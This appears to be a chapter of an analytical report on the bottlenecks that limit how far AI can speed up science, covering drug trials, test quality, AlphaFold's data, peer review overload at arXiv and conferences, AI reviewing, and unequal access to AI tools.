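Running experiments in parallel works when none of them needs another's result, and when there is enough money, equipment and people for all of them. In medicine, trial volunteers are scarce. Each approved drug takes roughly 6,000 of them, including those who test drugs that fail, based on averages from Sertkaya and colleagues. Getting ten times as many drugs approved would take ten times as many volunteers if the candidates were no better than today's. Companies already struggle to find volunteers. Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before,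 according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

### Better tests instead of more tests

Running more tests also achieves little if the tests are poor. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, point out that a chemist in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as one in the early 1980s, and that screening them became ten times cheaper. Yet the cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

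Their explanation is that many laboratory tests are poor predictors of what happens in people. They measure a test's predictive value by the correlation between candidates' test results and their eventual success, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. In their model, raising the correlation by 0.1 can make up for testing only a tenth or even a hundredth as many candidates.

A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the true quality of candidates follows a bell curve, and a company develops the one with the best test result. The table shows that candidate's average true quality, in standard deviations above the mean.

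| Correlation between test and true quality | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps more than testing ten times as many candidates, and raising it to 0.6 helps more than testing a hundred times as many.

AI can help researchers choose better experiments if it gives them information about the outcome that they don't already have. AlphaFold did this for Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her team knew that a protein on the egg called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had linked to reproduction, and the team guessed that it combined with two other sperm proteins to recognise Bouncer. Further experiments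 supported the guess. Without the prediction, the team might have tested hundreds of other proteins first.

For many diseases, nobody has this kind of information yet. Scannell and Bosley suspect that good tests are getting rarer. When a test predicted human results well, companies used it to find good drugs and then had less reason to keep working on that disease. That leaves diseases with bad tests, such as Alzheimer's. If they are right, this is one reason drug discovery gets harder over time, and AI could help with this problem only by finding better tests.

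### Simulating experiments

A good enough simulation would make some experiments unnecessary. Researchers can trust a simulation if someone has checked it against real results in cases similar to theirs.

AlphaFold passed this kind of check. Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked teams to predict protein structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 points out of 100 before 2018. AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, and the assessors treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result.

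Medicine has long used animals as a cruder stand-in for human patients. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026), a review of treatments for acute injuries, followed 83 drug treatments that researchers had tested in small rodents. Regulators approved three as new treatments for the same injury, or only one or two if we exclude drugs that failed after approval.

Computer models of how patients or cancer cells will respond to a drug would be much faster than animal tests, but they have a similar weakness. *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* (2026) warns that information about the test cases often leaks into the data a model learns from. The model then looks accurate in testing but does worse on new cases. A company that skipped a trial because of such a model would be relying on predictions that had not been properly tested.

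### Changing the rules for trials

Regulators can also speed up drug development. For the AIDS drug saquinavir, they developed faster procedures, which cut the usual 10 to 15 years to 6. AIDS was an emergency, so patients and regulators had good reason to accept more risk. Doctors could also tell whether the drug was working by measuring the amount of virus in a patient's blood, without waiting to see who survived.

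Few diseases have such a quick and reliable sign, and without one, faster paperwork saves much less time. Abolishing FDA review would take 16 months off the 117 in the table, or 14 percent. Companies also cause some of the delay, which they could reduce without any change in the rules by shortening the gaps between one trial and the next. Those gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

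Better drugs would make shorter trials possible too, as Amodei argues. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit is roughly proportional to:

1 / (size of the benefit)²

A trial of a drug that works twice as well therefore needs a quarter as many patients. At today's pace, enrolling them would take about four months instead of 16.

Safety testing is harder to speed up. If a side effect doesn't occur in any of n patients, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A trial that gives the drug to 630 people could miss a fatal reaction that affects one patient in 210, and a trial a quarter of that size could miss one that affects one in 53. The review of acute injury treatments found that, of the seven drugs that counted as approved under a looser definition, six later raised major safety concerns that earlier laboratory and animal studies had not predicted. Shorter trials would leave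 doctors to discover more of these problems after approval.

### Why AlphaFold is hard to repeat

Each of these approaches except changing the rules works better with more data, and AlphaFold had unusually good data. Researchers had measured about 130,000 different protein structures since the early 1970s. Measuring them again today, at $100,000 each, would cost $13 billion. Leading journals have required authors to deposit their structures in a public database since the 1990s, so the results were all in one place and in the same form. AlphaFold also learned from the sequences of related proteins in many organisms, which became plentiful once reading DNA was cheap.

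Data in the same field quickly becomes scarce after that. The public database ChEMBL holds more than 24 million measurements of how strongly particular molecules bind to particular targets, mostly proteins. But only about 1 percent of the half-million best-documented proteins had any such measurement between 2017 and 2024. Drug companies have many more results, including failures that would be useful, but often don't publish them.

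Data on what works in people are even scarcer. The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025. If each approval takes about five phase 2 candidates, researchers learn whether a drug seems to work in patients fewer than 400 times a year. At that rate, collecting as many examples as AlphaFold had would take more than 300 years. Those examples would also be harder to learn from, because trials differ in their patients, doses and ways of measuring success.

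Laboratories could produce some of the missing data on purpose. Robots like A-Lab's are well suited to repeating a measurement thousands of times and can record failures as easily as successes. Money may not be the main obstacle, since $13 billion is about what companies spend to get 29 drugs approved. But someone has to decide what to measure and pay for it long before anyone knows whether the data will be useful. Biologists set up the protein database in 1972, almost fifty years before AlphaFold 2.

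## Whether people and institutions can keep pace

Research includes deciding which measurements are worth paying for, checking results, and deciding whether to rely on them. People still do most of this work, and AI adds to it by making hypotheses and papers easier to produce. In *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Google DeepMind says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

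### More ideas than scientists can test

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of a backlog of untested hypotheses. It reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group. The scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

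Saving seven hours lets someone who works 45 hours a week get about 18 percent more done. But 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced, according to Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, whom Peter Hall quotes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. If the seven hours don't already allow for checking, spending a quarter of them on it cuts the gain from 18 to 13 percent.

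About 44 percent of the scientists also said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that checking differs by field. A computer scientist can read the code, but a biologist may have to run a laboratory experiment to test a prediction.

The team recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. With 637 people, chance could move the 41 percent by about four points either way, too little to change the overall finding. A skewed sample could matter more, because frequent users probably save more time than their colleagues. Seven hours is therefore probably too high for scientists in general.

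People are also bad at judging how much time AI saves them, as METR's 2025 trial of programmers showed. Scientists can more easily tell whether their list of untested ideas is getting longer, but they may not know why. The list could be growing because AI helps them produce ideas faster, or because the laboratory lost a technician and runs fewer tests.

Most of the study's authors work at Google, which sells AI and so benefits if the study finds large time savings. The results on backlogs and checking are less flattering to Google's products, so those results are somewhat more believable. One of the study's leaders, Alex Imas, has bet against very fast economic growth, so the team weren't all enthusiasts.

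A similar OpenAI study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), is based partly on what scientists did rather than what they remembered. It covers more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer. That figure excludes any checking they did elsewhere, such as repeating a calculation. In the accompanying survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but the respondents had signed up for OpenAI's academic plan.

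A backlog of untested ideas can grow even when testing speeds up. If a laboratory goes from having 12 ideas a year and testing ten to having 100 and testing 11, it tests more ideas but its backlog grows faster. A longer list can also help. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and a laboratory can test only the most promising fifth. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory can test the most promising tenth instead. If its ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the average tested idea improves from 0.70 to 0.88 standard deviations above the mean. If the ranking is no better than chance, the extra ideas don't help.

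This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the old ones. Codreanu's team didn't measure their quality, though he suspects that many are worth considering. He also expects AI to help rank them. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers judged hypotheses from their own papers and from AI. If AI rarely rejects ideas, as the title suggests, it won't be much use for shortening a list of them.

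### Limits on submissions

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science usually post their papers on arXiv, a free website, before peer review. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. These led to almost 9,000 support requests for its staff and volunteer moderators. On 1 October arXiv therefore limited everyone to two submissions a month temporarily, while it improves its tools and procedures.

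The AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years, while the others roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Moderators were seeing more thin papers and more "salami papers", made by splitting one study into several. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so authors have a reason to send only their better work. But the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit.

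Even with the cap, submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At two papers each, that takes at least 21,076 submitters. The cap may have stopped a few very prolific people, but it can't do much about many people who each submit one or two papers.

The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap ties the pace of science to how much time its volunteers have, when AI lets some researchers get from a question to a result in days. This describes the cap fairly, but researchers can still post papers elsewhere, so the cap limits access to one well-known website more than it limits research. SocArXiv, which hosts social science papers, has had the same trouble. It turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to ease the pressure on its moderators,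 according to its director, Philip Cohen (2026).

Conferences have to choose among the papers they receive. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecasts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. To prevent even faster growth, the organisers limited each author to five papers. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions.

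The committee has 99 members. If three members read each paper without outside help, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 when there were 800 submissions.

The organisers also worried that authors might not understand their own papers, because AI can now solve an important problem for someone who knows little about the field. They therefore require a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining each paper. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This makes it harder to submit a paper that nobody understands, since learning a proof well enough to explain it can take far longer than generating it.

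One institution's rules can add to another's workload. STOC required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the conference's 2 November deadline. Submissions to arXiv rose by 1,789 between September and October, which is close to the number of STOC papers. Many of those authors would have posted their papers anyway, but the deadline may have contributed to the record number of submissions.

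The largest AI conferences have grown faster still. ICLR went from 12,000 submissions for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. But reviewing doesn't always fall behind. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) doubled to nearly 29,000, while its programme committee tripled to 28,000, leaving fewer papers per member than the year before.

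This was possible because every new author is a potential reviewer. The AAAI papers came from 75,000 authors, so three reviews per paper would have required only a little over one review from each author. If AI lets each author write three times as many papers, each has to write three times as many reviews, and many authors are students with little experience. From 2027, CVPR, a computer vision conference, will let authors submit only one paper that has no experienced reviewer among its authors.

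Some computer scientists want to remove the reward for writing so many papers. *How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, November 2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A fourth new paper would then add nothing to an application. The proposal addresses the cause that Narayanan and Kapoor identify, that universities count papers, but it would work only if most departments adopted it.

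All these rules are good evidence that moderators, reviewers and hiring committees are overloaded, but weaker evidence that the overload slows progress. Other scientists can use a correct result as soon as its author posts it, and a company can test a promising material without waiting for a journal. Peer review delays scientists' credit for their results more than it delays the use of those results, except where nobody will act on a result until a trusted reviewer has approved it.

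### Whether AI can do the reviewing

AI that can write papers may also be able to review them. King and Worthington (2026) make the strongest claim of this kind in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better by every measure they could construct.

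Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study they cite, covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. They also list work from 2025 that found other weaknesses in AI reviews, including failure to reward novelty and vulnerability to manipulation.

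Better reviews may also have little effect on which papers are accepted. *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Researchers submitting 16,877 papers agreed to let reviewers use language models for certain tasks. The organisers randomly chose 1,686 of these papers and told their reviewers not to use AI at all. The ban had almost no effect on scores or decisions. When AI was allowed, reviews were 5.5 to 7 percent longer, and people rated them very slightly better.

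*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5 percent of reviewers who were banned from using language models admitted using one. Among those allowed to use AI for some tasks, 36.5 percent admitted using it for prohibited ones. The experiment therefore compared more AI use with less, and a ban that everyone followed might have had a larger effect. It also tested AI only as an assistant, so it can't show what would happen if AI made the decisions.

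Another concern is whether AI reviewers score papers consistently. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which the most consistent AI model gave the same score in ten repeated reviews for only 56.5 percent of papers. A model can score fairly consistently and still get this result, because a reviewer that gives a paper its usual score 94.5 percent of the time will do so ten times in a row for only about 57 percent of papers. Human reviewers often disagree with each other too. Consistency alone also doesn't make a reviewer useful, since one that gave every paper a six would be perfectly consistent.

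AI seems useful for finding mistakes. Voss reports that the company GPTZero found more than 50 made-up claims that several human reviewers had missed in ICLR submissions. Google offers authors an AI tool that checks papers before they submit them. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35.4 percent of ICML authors with theoretical results who answered a survey said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer, but if even a tenth of authors fix a serious mistake before submitting, reviewers have fewer to find.

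The same tools could make AI reviewers less reliable. If authors can run a conference's AI reviewer on their drafts, they can revise until it rates them highly, whether or not the research improves. Its scores would then be a weaker sign of quality, as polished prose already is. A check avoids this problem only if a result must be correct to pass, as with a proof verified by computer.

Outside mathematics, checking a result usually means replicating it. AI could rerun the analysis in most computational papers if it had the data and code, which authors often fail to share. Journals could fix that by refusing papers without them. Repeating an experiment is harder. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Peter Hall that the experiments laboratories can automate so far are mostly in chemistry, and only some of those, and that work with animals is much harder. An AI reviewer can tell from a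 paper that an experiment had no control group, but not that the cells were contaminated.

The ecologist Zhao Bin (2026) of Fudan University nevertheless thinks today's problems are temporary. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, had argued in an editorial that AI was making scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive. Zhao replies that journals were already slow and expensive, and that AI could do the rough screening while people judge originality and ethics. The evidence on reviewing mostly supports him about screening. STOC has already changed its rules to allow more AI screening, by making submissions public so that reviewers can use language models without breaking confidentiality.

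### Unequal access in universities

Researchers can also fall behind because they can't get the best AI or don't know how to use it. Aiken (2026) cites a 2025 survey of researchers worldwide in which 58 percent used AI tools, up from 37 percent a year earlier, but only 27 percent thought they had adequate training. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes AI adoption as uneven across fields.

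Unequal access to ordinary chatbots is probably the easiest part to fix. A subscription costs little compared with a scientist's salary, and companies have reasons to offer free or cheap access to universities. The ICLR organisers say they are offering Google's checking tool so that all authors can benefit equally.

Running thousands of AI agents, training a specialised model or building an automated laboratory costs far more. Codreanu and colleagues cite research warning that these costs could widen the gap between rich and poor laboratories. Zou says automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Money can't buy access to the most capable models if their developers haven't released them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's faster algorithms came from an unreleased model, so a theorist elsewhere couldn't have repeated the search with it.

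It is harder to say how much unequal access slows science overall. If half of all researchers double their output and the rest stay the same, total output still rises by 50 percent. The loss is greatest where the people without access have knowledge that others lack, such as a doctor's knowledge of a rare disease or a botanist's knowledge of one region's plants. Unequal access also affects careers, because researchers with better tools can publish more. A cap on papers reduces that advantage, though it has drawbacks.

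### What money and new rules can change

More money could shorten several of these queues. Journals and websites could pay reviewers and moderators instead of relying on volunteers. Governments could buy computing power for universities and fund more laboratory work, although training technicians takes time.

University laboratories often can't turn the time AI saves into money for experiments. Suppose a scientist earns $150,000 a year and AI saves seven hours of a 45-hour week. That time is worth about $23,000 a year, but the laboratory still pays the same salary, so it has no more to spend on experiments. Benjamin Jones's higher ceilings are therefore out of reach, because they apply only if laboratories move what they save to the slow tasks. Funders could change this by letting scientists spend more of a grant on experiments and less on staff.

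Rules can change quickly too, as STOC and arXiv have shown, and even rules for clinical trials changed during the AIDS epidemic. Increasing how much people can learn is harder. STOC's organisers say the conference exists to select the best papers and to let people learn about new developments. AI may soon be able to do much of the selecting. But if the conference accepted twice as many papers, attendees would still have the same number of hours to listen to talks.

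Clear AI explanations can loosen even this limit. If they halve the time it takes to learn a result, people can learn twice as many. People also don't need to understand everything they use. Once tests show that a battery material works, an engineer can use it without knowing how an AI system found it. Human attention is a firm limit only where people have to understand a result or agree to it. It may take years to persuade doctors to change how they treat patients, or voters to accept a risky technology, even when the evidence arrives in a week.
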